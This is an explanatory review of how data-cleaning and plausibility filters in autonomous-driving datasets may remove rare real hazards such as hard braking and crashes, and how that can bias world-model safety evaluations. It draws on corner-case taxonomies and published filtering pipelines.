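# Does plausibility filtering blind learned world models to rare dangerous events?

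## World models, plausibility filters and four ways a hazard goes missing

A world model is a model that learns from recordings to predict future states or video of an environment, often given the actions an agent will take. Engineers build them for self-driving cars and robots, and increasingly use them to check whether a car or robot is safe before it operates around people. Recordings contain errors, such as a car that seems to jump ten metres sideways between two frames, so developers usually clean the data before training. In doing so, they may discard some real events as impossible.

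The 100-Car study, an American project, fitted cars with sensors and cameras to record ordinary driving. In one near-crash, a driver was following another car through a right turn, both at about 28 km/h, when the car in front stopped suddenly. *Analyses Using Vehicle-Based Data*, a chapter from the National Academies Press, reconstructs the event from the speedometer and forward radar. The lead car slowed gently for about three seconds, then braked at about 7.4 m/s². The driver behind braked at about 6.6 m/s² and stopped without contact.

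*A Review on Trajectory Datasets on Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2024) describes a cleaning rule that deletes every data point more than three standard deviations from the mean. The review does not apply the rule to this event, so what follows is an estimate. *Physics-Informed Diffusion Models for Vehicle Speed Trajectory Generation* (2026) gives a variance of 0.51 for acceleration in real driving. If acceleration was measured in m/s², the standard deviation is about 0.7 m/s² and the rule deletes everything beyond about 2.1 m/s². The lead car braked more than three times as hard as that, so the rule would delete its braking even if the standard deviation were three times as large.

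Other measurements are consistent with this result. Lee, Llaneras and colleagues (2007), in *Analyses of Rear-End Crashes and Near-Crashes*, a report on the same study, define a near-crash as an event that demands a rapid manoeuvre close to the limits of the vehicle. The median peak braking of following drivers was 0.74 g in near-crashes, against 0.19 g in ordinary driving, and only about one ordinary braking event in 2,000 exceeded 0.7 g. Emergencies are statistical outliers almost by definition. Chevalier, Chevalier and colleagues (2016) studied older drivers in Sydney in *Naturalistic rapid deceleration data*, and set 7.35 m/s² as the threshold for the events they wanted to *collect*.

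The question is whether a world model trained on cleaned data predicts too few emergencies, and whether a car then looks safer inside the model than it is on the road.

### What a world model takes in and puts out

World models for driving video take recent camera frames, usually together with the car's intended speed and steering, and generate the frames that should follow. Many first compress the sensor data into a compact internal code, called a latent representation, and predict how that code will change instead of predicting pixels directly (see Zeng and Dong's 2026 survey, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*). Some then decode the predicted code into video, and others into a map of which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied. Each prediction feeds the next, so small errors accumulate.

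Trajectory models drop the pictures and keep the positions. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, set out the usual scheme. The model receives the state of every road user and traffic light at time t (call it Cₜ) and a fixed map M. It returns a probability for each possible set of next moves, the simulator draws one set at random, and everybody advances by a fraction of a second:

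aₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | Cₜ, M),  Cₜ₊₁ = Step(Cₜ, aₜ₊₁)

Then the cycle starts again from the new state. A robot video model works much like a driving model. It takes an image of the workspace and the motions the robot is about to make, say a gripper closing on a cup, and generates a video in which the cup rises, slips or tips over.

A simulated future of this kind is called a rollout. Because the draws are random, rollouts from the same starting scene can differ, which makes a world model useful as a safety evaluator, meaning a simulator or world model whose rollouts engineers use to judge how safe a policy is. The policy is the program that chooses the vehicle's or robot's actions. In each rollout, the policy chooses an action based on the predicted scene, the world model predicts the result, and the cycle repeats. Engineers then count the rollouts that went badly.

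*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) puts the count in formal terms. Let X be a traffic situation, including how the other drivers behave, and let P₀ be the distribution that says how often each situation occurs. Let f(X) be a safety score for what happens to the car, with low values bad, and γ the score below which the outcome counts as a failure. The quantity of interest is

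p = P₀( f(X) ≤ γ )

and the plain estimate of it is the share of rollouts that fail. Three collisions in 10,000 rollouts give an estimate of 3 in 10,000. Everything rests on P₀. When a world model supplies it, and the model seldom or never produces a certain kind of emergency, the failures that would have followed from that emergency drop out of the count.

Engineers counted simulated crashes before world models existed. In *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation*, Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2023) describe how engineers run conventional traffic simulations with and without a given safety system, for up to millions of simulated hours, and compare the crash counts. They also warn that the ordinary driving data those simulators are based on contains few crashes, most of them mild.

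### Plausibility filters

A plausibility filter is any rule or model that removes training examples because they look physically impossible, erroneous or anomalous. Developers have good reason to want one, because public driving datasets hold noisy estimates of where other road users were. In the noise model that Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2022) use in *An Empirical Bayes Analysis of Object Trajectory Representation Models*, the error grows with distance from the recording car. A small error in position becomes a large error in acceleration. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) shows that a driver in NGSIM, a set of American vehicle recordings, appears to switch between hard braking and hard acceleration several times a second. Nobody drives like that, so the switching is an artefact, an apparent event that comes from a sensor, tracking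 or labelling error.

The simplest filters are limits on speed and acceleration. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) discards a vehicle's trajectory if its estimated acceleration is outside the range from −10 to +6 m/s². The near-crash described above would pass this filter, so the effect of filtering depends greatly on the limits a developer chooses. *HERMES* (2026), a system for predicting traffic conflicts at junctions, excludes observations of pedestrians who move faster than 3 m/s. Its developers chose that limit to preserve rapid pedestrian responses, but 3 m/s is a jogging pace, and a child who runs into the road may well exceed it.

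Overlap checks detect vehicles whose outlines intersect or that are on ground where cars cannot drive. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) removes frames in which more than 30% of a vehicle's outline lies over non-drivable ground or a car park, to exclude vehicles that are parked or off the map. This rule can also remove frames in which a car has just left the road in a crash.

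An anomaly score measures how unusual an example is compared with the rest, and the three-standard-deviation rule is its crudest version. Other rules target one suspicious pattern. *TrafficBots* (2023), a world model for traffic, drops vehicles that hardly move but turn sharply, because tracking errors cause that pattern, but a car spun round by a collision could leave a similar trace. For video, a developer may train a classifier to score each clip for blur, flicker or abrupt changes and then keep only the clean clips, though crash footage can have all three. In robotics, developers often keep only successful demonstrations. This is a plausibility filter only loosely, in that the developer treats a failed attempt as an error to remove.

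Some pipelines repair data instead of deleting it. Where a car decelerates harder than 7.5 m/s², *Research on the construction method of vehicle driving cycle* (2020) replaces the speed reading with the average of its two neighbours. The trip stays in the dataset, but any emergency braking in it looks milder than it was.

The best argument for plausibility filtering is that real collisions are very rare in recorded traffic. *trajdata* (2023), a software library that brings many trajectory datasets into one format, treats overlaps between vehicles as a sign of annotation error because virtually all the recorded traffic is free of real collisions. *Direct Preference Optimization-Enhanced Multi-Guided Diffusion Model for Traffic Scenario Generation* (2025) reports that 13.9% of road users in the training part of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, have an apparent collision in their recorded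 past. Parked and stopped vehicles that conflict with the map cause problems because models trained on them make stationary cars move abruptly to avoid collisions that never happened. Since an overlap in a log is nearly always an artefact, developers have good reason to delete overlaps, but they may delete a rare real collision along with them.

### Four ways a hazard goes missing

A hazard is a real event or situation that can cause harm, whether or not it looks unusual. A hazard can be absent from a world model's rollouts for four reasons, only one of which is a plausibility filter on the training data.

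A hazard may be missing from the data because nobody recorded it. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) gave this problem its name. Dangerous events are very infrequent, and driving involves so many variables that any particular dangerous combination is rarer still. In *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, Kim and Choi (2026) write that such events occur too seldom for data-driven methods to model them or generalise to them. The rear-end events that Lee and colleagues analysed in the 100-Car data included 6,547 incidents, 450 near-crashes and 27 crashes. A much larger American study, SHRP 2, yielded about 7,000 verified near-crashes, which *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) reports alongside 34.5 million miles of driving. That is, very roughly, one near-crash every few thousand miles.

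Instruments also limit what a log contains. The accelerometers in the Sydney study measured only up to 2 g, so they could not have captured the peak of a high-impact crash. Even when a log records an event, it can miss the cause. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes for an obstacle the recording vehicle cannot see. The braking was correct, but in the data the car appears to stop for no reason, so an anomaly filter might flag it.

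A hazard can also go missing because it was recorded only where it ended safely. *INTERACTION Dataset* (2019) introduced a collection of traffic filmed at busy junctions and roundabouts. It includes a driver with right of way who has to swerve to avoid a car coming out of a side road, and one slight collision. A model trained on many such swerves and almost no collisions may predict that drivers in that position will get out of the way. This is survivorship bias, a distortion caused by data in which most interactions ended safely. Researchers have tried to measure it in driving models.

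A hazard can also be recorded and then removed during cleaning, as in the opening example. Checks against physical limits are not the only cleaning steps that do this. The team that reconstructed the near-crash had 33 crashes and near-crashes and analysed seven, chosen for the quality and completeness of the data. It excluded many of the others because of radar or speedometer faults, but several because a driver swerved, merged or changed lanes and the forward radar could not follow the lead car properly. Selecting for data quality therefore also affected which hazards the team studied. Wu and colleagues kept 171 of 272 near-crashes, requiring at least three seconds of usable data and fitted accelerations within ±1 g. Chevalier and colleagues, by contrast, inspected many of their braking events individually, including the most extreme, and kept all 473. That is feasible for a few hundred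 events but much harder for the 480,000 scenes of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, on which many traffic models train.

Finally, a hazard can be in the training data but missing from the model's output. A generator may suffer mode collapse, in which it reproduces a few common patterns and neglects the others. Or the model may learn a rare move but the sampling procedure may exclude it, because many traffic simulators draw only from the K most probable moves at each step. Wang and colleagues add a learned evaluator that makes badly rated moves less likely, and they trained it on rules that label collisions as abnormal. This is reasonable because simulators do produce senseless crashes, but a realistic crash gets the same label. Such plausibility filtering of the output can make hazards rarer even when the training data is left unchanged.

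Filtering here means only the removal of recorded events from the training data. The same gap can appear when nobody recorded a hazard, or when the data contain only its harmless versions. In the 100-Car data, 27 of the 477 rear-end crashes and near-crashes, or about 6%, were crashes. Without those 27, the data would suggest that such a conflict never ends in a crash. A model fitted to the remaining data would be equally wrong whether a filter had deleted the crashes or no camera had been there. A developer can recover filtered events by loosening the filter, but events that nobody recorded have to come from new data or from simulation.

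### What would count as evidence

The most direct test would be to train the same world model on the same recordings with and without the filter, then start both versions shortly before real crashes and near-crashes that neither has seen. If the filtered version predicts fewer of them, the filter is the cause. The evidence would be stronger if a policy's estimated failure rate in the filtered version were also lower than its real failure rate. The test would also need a count of the real hazards among the discarded examples, because a filter that removes only artefacts cannot cause the model to miss hazards.

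Experiments on models that never saw extreme events, whatever the reason, test part of the argument, namely whether a model can predict events missing from its training data. If it can, even strict filtering matters much less. Otherwise, filters can do harm, but how many hazards they remove in practice remains an open question.

Several findings would count against the claim. The discarded examples might be almost all artefacts, or the examples that developers keep might include enough similar hazards. The unfiltered model might do no better than the filtered one, because rarity and survivorship bias had already left too few hazards in the data. It might even do worse, since a model that reproduces artefacts that look like collisions will overcount crashes. Some filtering should therefore make a safety estimate more accurate. Whether the estimate ends up too high or too low depends on how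 many real hazards the filter removes along with the artefacts, and on how the model treats the remaining data.

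## Corner-case taxonomies and which hazards look implausible

A plausibility filter removes a hazard only if the hazard breaks one of the filter's rules. Braking at 7.4 m/s² may break one, but running a red light at a steady 50 km/h will not, unless the filter also has data on the traffic lights. Researchers in automated driving call such events corner cases and have sorted them into types for years. A corner case is a situation that is rare or unexpected for a driving system, whether or not it is dangerous. The researchers mostly wanted to find and keep these situations, but their taxonomies also help predict what a filter would delete.

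*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) defines a corner case as a situation where a relevant object is in a relevant location and a modern driving system cannot predict it. Later papers often cite this definition. An aircraft that suddenly enters the camera image is unpredictable, but it is rarely a corner case because it hardly ever matters for driving. A pedestrian who behaves erratically is a relevant object, but not a corner case if far from the car's path. A dangerous event that the system can predict does not count either, because the system should be able to deal with it.

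Their proposed detector predicts the next camera frame, compares it with the real one, and checks whether the errors fall on a moving object, such as a person or a car, that will cross the vehicle's path. Engineers could run it over a large video archive, keep the high-scoring clips, and repeat them in training to give rare situations more weight. A plausibility filter that removes clips with high prediction error would delete many of the same clips. Prediction error alone measures only how unusual a clip is, so the detector also needs to check the object's relevance to the vehicle's path to identify hazards.

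### Five levels, from pixels to scenarios

The best-known taxonomy sorts corner cases into five levels by how hard they are, in theory, to detect. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) describes the levels with examples detailed enough to film.

Pixel-level corner cases are disturbances in the image itself, such as overexposure from the light outside when a car nears the end of a tunnel on a sunny day. A classifier that screens video for quality might remove this clip, but checks on speed, acceleration or overlap would keep it, because they use only the positions of road users.

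At the domain level, the surroundings change while the objects in them stay familiar. For example, a car from continental Europe comes out of the Channel Tunnel, and everyone is driving on the left. This is physically normal, so fixed limits let it through. An anomaly score might flag it if British recordings make up only a very small share of the data.

The object level covers things the model has never seen, such as a bear in a residential street. An anomaly score computed on images could flag the bear, but limits on vehicle motion would not. A dataset can also exclude the bear without anyone judging whether it is plausible. For example, *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the road users in three large datasets into vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and leaves everything else out of its analysis.

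Scene-level corner cases involve familiar objects in an unusual place or number, such as a tree lying across the street after a storm. Cars that slow down and steer around the tree stay within any sensible acceleration limit, but a check for drivable ground could remove those that cut across the verge.

Scenario-level cases unfold over time and may look normal in every frame. For example, a car in the next lane moves over without signalling, and the driver behind has to brake hard. A check that examines one frame at a time won't flag this, but an acceleration limit may remove the braking if the developer sets it low enough.

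For most of these levels, Breitenstein and colleagues favour detectors trained only on normal driving, since a detector trained on particular corner cases may learn to recognise only those. This is a sensible way to find unexpected events, but the resulting score measures only how far an input is from normal driving, so a broken sensor and a real emergency can get similar scores.

*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021), by Heidecker and colleagues, extends the scheme to radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021), by Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, summarises the extended scheme. Faults such as dead pixels go into a sensor layer. The domain, object and scene levels form a content layer, and scenarios form a temporal layer. The extension also adds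 a method layer for failures of the model itself, for instance those caused by a lack of knowledge due to incomplete training data. If cleaning removes every hard-braking cut-in from the training data and a model then fails on one, the failure belongs in the method layer. It would also belong there if nobody had ever recorded a cut-in, so the layer does not distinguish data that was removed from data that was never collected.

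### Corner cases in trajectory data

Many plausibility filters work on positions and speeds, and a scheme built around images is a poor guide to such data. *Space, Time, and Interaction* (Rösch, Heidecker et al., 2022) therefore presents a taxonomy for trajectories. It has 31 categories and sorts each case by its cause and by the data needed to detect it. The causes include misperception, bad decisions, high risk tolerance and mechanical faults.

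The data needed to detect an event matters most for filtering, because a filter cannot flag the event without that data. In some cases the road user's own track is enough. A burst tyre, a corner taken too fast, a collision or a violent swerve all produce unusual speeds or accelerations, so simple limits on those values can remove them. Detecting tailgating requires comparing the tracks of both vehicles. Detecting a car going the wrong way down a one-way street requires a map, and detecting a driver who takes another's right of way requires both the map and the other driver's track. Rösch and colleagues note that the track of a car that runs a red light does not differ from that of a car obeying the rules.

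Crude filters therefore disproportionately remove the most violent events. A dataset filtered this way could keep many examples of cars running red lights but lose some of the crashes that followed.

Recording errors have their own row in the taxonomy, alongside burst tyres and brake failures. Rösch and colleagues point out that a suitable statistical model of the measurement can account for outliers and missing values, which suggests modelling them as an alternative to deleting them.

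The taxonomy's categories overlap. If a driver blinded by low winter sun fails to yield to another car, the cause could be the light, the driver's perception, or a willingness to approach the junction too fast. Rösch and colleagues recommend assigning such a case to several categories. That is reasonable for analysing an accident, but it prevents anyone from adding up the categories to estimate what share of hazards a filter might remove.

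They also applied the scheme to 13 hours of recordings from 14 cameras at a junction in Braunschweig, Germany, where drivers kept making U-turns despite a sign prohibiting the manoeuvre. The team found one U-turn by placing virtual lines across the junction's entry and exit and looking for a vehicle track that crossed both. They recognised it as unusual only because they knew the layout and the rule.

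### Known, unknown and dangerous

Breitenstein and colleagues divide scenario-level corner cases by whether the system has encountered similar situations before and whether there is a risk of collision. An *anomalous* scenario is unknown and very dangerous, as when a person hidden by a construction trailer steps into the road just in front of the car. A *novel* scenario is unknown but adds no danger, as when a system trained on lane changes and turns has to join a motorway. A *risky* scenario is familiar from the data but still dangerous, such as overtaking a cyclist on a street without a cycle lane.

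Rarity and danger are separate properties. Drivers overtake cyclists every day, so an anomaly score is unlikely to flag a normal overtake. But a check for overlapping objects may delete the rare case where the car clips the bicycle, which would leave only the safe examples of a risky scenario.

Whether a scenario counts as known also depends on the training data. If a filter deleted every clip in which a pedestrian appears from behind an obstacle, that scenario would change from risky to anomalous for any model trained on the rest. The literature already disagrees about this kind of event. Breitenstein and colleagues class the person behind the trailer as anomalous, whereas Bogdoll and colleagues class a pedestrian briefly hidden by a turning car as risky.

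Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, make this dependence on data the definition itself. Let x be a sensor reading, such as an image, and y its label. Let P_D be the distribution of the examples seen in training. A new example is a corner case if

P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

A *semantic* corner case is an image that looks familiar as a whole but has a part whose appearance and label are both new (P_D(y) ≈ 0). In a *covariate* corner case, the whole input looks unfamiliar (P_D(x) ≈ 0), although the things in it are familiar (P_D(y) > 0). Cityscapes, a set of street images, contains no aeroplanes and no bad weather, so for a model trained on it, an aeroplane would be a semantic corner case and fog a covariate one.

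The old pixel and domain levels become covariate cases, and the object level and most of the scene level become semantic ones. Scenarios fit less well, because the definition applies to one sample at a time. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of a child who may appear from between parked cars, a danger that a driver has to infer because the image does not contain it. They leave cases that unfold over time to future work.

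Under this definition, an event stops being a corner case once developers add examples of it to the training data, and removing the only examples of an event makes it one. An anomaly score ranks examples highest in sparse regions of the data, where few others could replace them. The formula does not include danger. The definition also does not depend on why examples are missing, so it covers both hazards that nobody recorded and hazards that a filter deleted.

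Schmidt and colleagues also criticise taxonomies built from examples. Such taxonomies, including the one by Breitenstein and colleagues, list traffic jams as anomalies, but the BMW and Daimler systems that take over driving under limited conditions operate only in traffic jams.

### Looking wrong and being dangerous

The survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes anomalies from challenging situations, since either can occur without the other. An unusual object far from the road is an anomaly but poses no problem for the car. High speed, low visibility and a sharp turn may each be normal and still be hazardous together. The survey reports a proposal to call a single extreme value an edge case and a rare combination of normal values a corner case, although many papers use the terms interchangeably. A rule that checks one variable at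 a time, such as the three-standard-deviation rule, can catch the extreme value but misses the combination.

The table sorts eight events by whether they are dangerous and whether a filter would probably flag them, assuming the filter has video, tracks and lane directions but no traffic-light data.

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks ordinary** | A car joins a motorway. Cars queue in a rush-hour jam. | A car runs a red light at normal speed. A pedestrian walks out from behind a parked trailer. |
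| **Looks anomalous** | A tracking glitch makes a car appear to drive backwards at high speed. An aircraft crosses the camera image. | A driver comes the wrong way along a motorway. A load falls off a lorry. |

A tracking glitch and a wrong-way driver can both appear in the data as a vehicle moving against traffic, so a rule that deletes such vehicles removes both. To tell them apart, a developer would need other evidence, such as whether the vehicle's position jumps between frames or whether other drivers swerve. A falling load raises a similar problem because an object that suddenly appears in the middle of the road can look like a false detection.

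The two events at the top right would probably pass even a strict filter, so a good deal of danger would remain in the data. Some placements depend on the filter. For example, a pedestrian who runs out instead of walking would exceed the 3 m/s limit described earlier and move to the bottom row.

Danger also depends on where things are. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that a taxonomy based on objects or appearance is not enough for testing planners, the programs that choose a car's path. A car must stop for a vehicle that blocks its lane, yield to one that has entered a junction, and may drive round one if there is room. They sorted hazards by the conflict each creates into six families, including sudden emergence, lane blockage and damaged road surfaces, and used image editing to insert hazards into real scenes. In the 3,181 edited scenes that passed review, seven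 planners chose paths that entered the danger zone 78% to 92% of the time. The experiment compared planners, not filtered and unfiltered data, so it supports the point about location but does not measure the effect of filtering.

### Toolkits that score safety relevance

A developer who wants to keep hazards while deleting artefacts needs a measure of danger that does not rest on unusualness. Glasmacher, Krajewski and Eckstein (2022), in *An Automated Analysis Framework for Trajectory Datasets*, score the two separately. Their anomaly score rises when a road user behaves unlike the rest of the recording, and their interaction score when road users affect one another. One ingredient of the interaction score is the deceleration needed to avoid a crash,

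DRAC = (v₂ − v₁)² / (2Δx)

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of two vehicles and Δx is the distance between them. A car closing at 10 m/s on another that is 10 metres ahead needs to brake at 5 m/s². Neither car has to move unusually for this number to be high, so it can reveal danger that a limit on acceleration would miss.

Glasmacher and colleagues multiply interaction by anomaly and call the result relevance. An odd turn at an empty junction therefore scores low unless another road user is involved. But the multiplication also lowers the score of dangerous situations that look ordinary, so a developer who protected only the most relevant clips would leave some of the events at the top right of the table unprotected.

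The toolkit's threshold for unusual braking or acceleration is 4 m/s² at speeds up to 50 km/h. Both drivers in the opening near-crash braked much harder than that, so the toolkit would flag the event, while a cleaning filter with the same threshold would delete it.

Navarro and colleagues built a newer toolkit that works on the Waymo, Argoverse 2 and nuPlan datasets. It combines measures of each road user's motion with measures of conflict between pairs, and gives extra weight to vulnerable road users. It can also test what would have happened if a road user had failed to react, by replacing that user's future motion with travel at constant speed and recalculating the conflict scores. If the scores rise by more than a set amount, the toolkit marks the scene as one that could have become critical. Under this test, the driver behind in the near-crash would continue at 28 km/h into a stopping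 car.

This test helps against survivorship bias because it finds danger in recordings that ended safely, but it cannot find danger in recordings that a filter has already deleted. Navarro and colleagues recalibrate their thresholds from each dataset's distribution of values. If earlier cleaning has removed the hardest braking, the thresholds will reflect only the milder braking that remains, and moderate braking may appear more extreme than it was on the road.

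### How often an anomaly is a hazard

The taxonomies identify hazards that filters could remove, but not how often filters remove them. To measure that, someone would have to sort the examples with the highest anomaly scores into artefacts, harmless oddities and dangerous events, and count each group. No study seems to have done this in full.

In *Detecting Edge Cases from Trajectory Datasets Using Deep Learning Based Outlier Detection*, Sonntag, Vater and colleagues (2024) searched for edge cases in exiD, a set of drone recordings of entrances and exits on German motorways. They cut 50,000 vehicle tracks into about 100,000 segments of up to ten seconds, and a neural network compressed each segment into a short list of numbers. Each segment's anomaly score was the distance from its list to the tenth-nearest list, so a segment scored high if few others resembled it. About 15 segments stood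 out from the rest.

Two high-scoring segments were errors in the dataset. In one, an object appeared to drive backwards at high speed, and in the other, the tracker had recorded one vehicle as two overlapping ones. But real events scored just as high. A truck in the exit lane drove slowly back into traffic instead of leaving the motorway. A car crossed several lanes and a solid line to stop in the emergency lane.

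The team then showed 21 developers of automated driving systems the high-scoring segments, without the errors, and ten segments chosen at random. The developers rated the random segments as rather normal. Their ratings of the high-scoring ones were spread fairly evenly from normal to very unusual. About 80% said the whole set contained at least one edge case, and roughly half of them named the car that stopped on the emergency lane.

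If a developer had used this score as a filter and deleted the 15 highest-scoring segments, most of the deleted data would have been real traffic. This is direct but slight evidence that an anomaly score can flag real events along with artefacts. But the sample is tiny, and Sonntag and colleagues designed the score to find unusual driving, so a filter designed to find tracking errors might do much better. They also asked the developers about unusualness and edge cases, not danger. The recordings contain no accidents, so the study cannot show whether a crash would have scored higher than a truck returning from an exit lane.

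## What published data pipelines remove, and why

Sonntag and colleagues could inspect the driving that their anomaly score picked out, but developers who clean training data seldom publish the data they remove. Many do publish their rules, and some give the share of data that the rules removed, which is enough to see which hazards were at risk of being removed. Nobody seems to have published a count of the real hazards removed by any of the pipelines below.

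### Errors in recorded trajectories

The case for cleaning the jittery NGSIM recordings is very strong. *Exploring the impact of microscopic features of traffic on macroscopic patterns* (Punzo, 2014) gives error rates for one set of recordings from Interstate 80 in California. Vehicles appeared to brake harder than 5 m/s² in 7% of the acceleration readings and to accelerate at more than 3 m/s² in 13%. Across the NGSIM datasets, between 4.0% and 12.4% of the pairs of leading and following vehicles had physically impossible spacing.

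One in 14 readings from I-80 shows braking at more than 5 m/s². Nearly all of these readings must be artefacts, because ordinary braking in the 100-Car study very rarely reached emergency levels.

Lyft's driving dataset has a similar problem. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, a 2024 comparison of driving datasets, reports that 9.57% of the 41 million road users in Lyft's training data broke the safety limit on acceleration, but only 0.05% broke the limit on time to collision. Some recorded speeds approached 100 m/s, or 360 km/h. If most of the extreme accelerations had been real emergencies, many more of these road users should have been close to hitting something.

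Researchers disagree about where to set the limits. *Evaluation of the Gradient Boosting of Regression Trees Method* (2018), a study of how drivers follow one another, treats any NGSIM acceleration or braking above 3 m/s² as unrealistic. Both drivers in the opening near-crash braked more than twice that hard. *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025) uses a normal range of −8 to +5 m/s², which includes both drivers' braking, and a limit of 15 m/s³ on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. *Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* (2025) adds that jerk should not change sign more than once in a second. A driver who brakes sharply twice in quick succession could break that rule. Both 2025 studies use their limits to measure how noisy a dataset is, but a developer could easily use the same limits to filter data.

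The errors also tend to occur where traffic is most dangerous. In congested traffic, braking spreads backwards from car to car in what traffic engineers call a shockwave. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) compares NGSIM with the original video and finds problems at almost every shockwave. A filter that deletes the stretches with errors will therefore also delete a lot of real braking, even if it has no false positives.

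Deleting bad points also leaves gaps in a vehicle's path. *Making NGSIM data usable for studies on traffic flow theory*, by Montanino and Punzo, describes a method for filling them. The method removes accelerations that no car could produce, rebuilds that part of the path and smooths away the remaining noise. The rebuilt path must cover the right distance and stay within a car's physical limits. A later version also keeps vehicles in the same lane from overlapping. That is sensible when overlaps are tracking errors, but if two cars had really touched, the method would separate them and the data would show a near miss.

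Some negative distances may describe real driving. *Evaluating the safety and efficiency impacts of forced lane change* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) used recorded trajectories to study drivers who force their way into another lane with "negative gaps". A rule that treats every negative gap as a tracking error could delete such manoeuvres.

### What the errors do to a model

Punzo tested whether the errors matter by fitting two standard traffic models to both the raw and the rebuilt I-80 data. The car-following model, which sets a driver's speed from the gap ahead, came out the same on both because it can only produce smooth driving and cannot fit the jitter. The lane-changing model came out different. When Punzo ran the two models together as a traffic simulation, the errors had less effect than expected, although the version fitted to the rebuilt data matched the real traffic slightly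 better.

This is some evidence that a model can cope with dirty data, but it probably does not carry over to learned world models. Punzo's models have a handful of parameters each and cannot represent a car that jerks back and forth. A large neural network can represent such motion, and the earlier example of parked cars that move abruptly to escape collisions that never happened suggests that such networks do learn from artefacts. Developers of world models therefore have more reason to clean their data than traffic engineers do. By Punzo's count, only 5 of 19 journal studies published on NGSIM since 2012 had filtered it.

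### Smoothing in the Waymo data

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains smoothed vehicle tracks. Waymo's software estimates each vehicle's position from later frames as well as earlier ones, which gives steady tracks with few breaks. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, argue that this smoothing also suppresses abrupt braking in response to hazards.

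To check the Waymo data against an outside source, they used video from a helicopter that had followed driverless taxis around Phoenix in January 2023. They picked out episodes in which one vehicle braked to a stop behind another, 38 from Phoenix and 775 from Waymo. From the Waymo episodes, they calculated the probability of each combination of gap, speed and speed difference leading to any other a tenth of a second later, then used those probabilities to score each Phoenix episode. The average probability per step was below 0.3 in five of the 38, which they regard as a significant departure from the Waymo data.

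Other comparisons gave similar results. In the Waymo data, when a light turned green, the second human driver in a queue crossed the line an average of 2.89 seconds after the first, compared with 2.31 seconds in an older study based on traffic cameras. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Waymo data contains too few short gaps and abrupt decelerations, so a model fitted to it may understate risk.

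The study shows that some real driving is missing from the data, but it does not claim to show that cleaning removed it. The Waymo recordings come from several cities and date from before 2021, and the taxis' software had changed by 2023, so smoothing may explain all, some or very little of the difference.

*trajdata* found that Waymo's data include many extreme acceleration and jerk values, some of which are probably overestimates. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues, because tracking errors can add false emergencies to a dataset while smoothing weakens the real ones.

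Zhang and colleagues also applied a plausibility filter, dropping any episode with an acceleration above 10 m/s² or a gap that changed by more than 30 metres in a tenth of a second. This removed under 1% of the candidate episodes in each dataset and hardly changed the averages. The filter probably did little harm, because these limits are generous and a real gap cannot change that fast. But near-crashes are so rare that a filter could remove them all without noticeably changing the averages.

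Other pipelines drop data because it does not suit their purpose. *ULTra-AV* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) combines 13 datasets to study how automated vehicles follow the car ahead. For datasets without lane information, it discards any path that a straight line fits poorly. This removes turns and lane changes, as intended, and perhaps also some swerves to avoid a crash. *FollowNet* (2023), a benchmark for the same task, leaves out Lyft episodes with long periods of slow or stationary traffic. Neither paper removed these recordings for being implausible, but a model trained on the remaining data still cannot learn from them.

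### NAVSIM and the human driver's bad moments

*NAVSIM* (2024) is a benchmark for driving policies. It uses about 120 hours of recordings from nuPlan, a large public driving dataset. A policy sees a recorded scene, plans the next four seconds, and receives a score between 0 and 1:

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress along the route. TTC is 0 if the car comes within a set time of a collision. C measures comfort by comparing acceleration and jerk with fixed limits.

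The developers use the same score to choose which scenes to keep. They drop a scene if a car that simply held its speed and direction would score above 0.8, because such a scene is too easy to be a useful test. They also drop it if the human driver's path scores below 0.8. The second rule ensures that every remaining scene has an acceptable solution. It also removes scenes with faulty labels, such as a box drawn so large around a parked car that the human driver appears to hit it.

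The second rule removes every scene in which the human driver caused a crash, left the road or had a close call as measured by time to collision (TTC). If the driver came too close to a collision, TTC is 0, and the score cannot exceed 7/12, or about 0.58, even with perfect progress and comfort. If the driver braked hard enough to bring C down to 0, the scene is kept only if progress was at least 0.92. The final test scenes reflect this, with the human driver scoring 100% on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision, and 99.9% on comfort.

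At two frames per second, 120 hours of driving is 864,000 frames. The training and test sets together hold about 115,000 samples, so roughly 13% remain. Most of the removed frames were probably easy driving, since most human driving is waiting or going straight at a steady speed. The main paper does not report how many scenes each rule removed, or whether anyone looked for real close calls among the scenes where the human driver scored badly.

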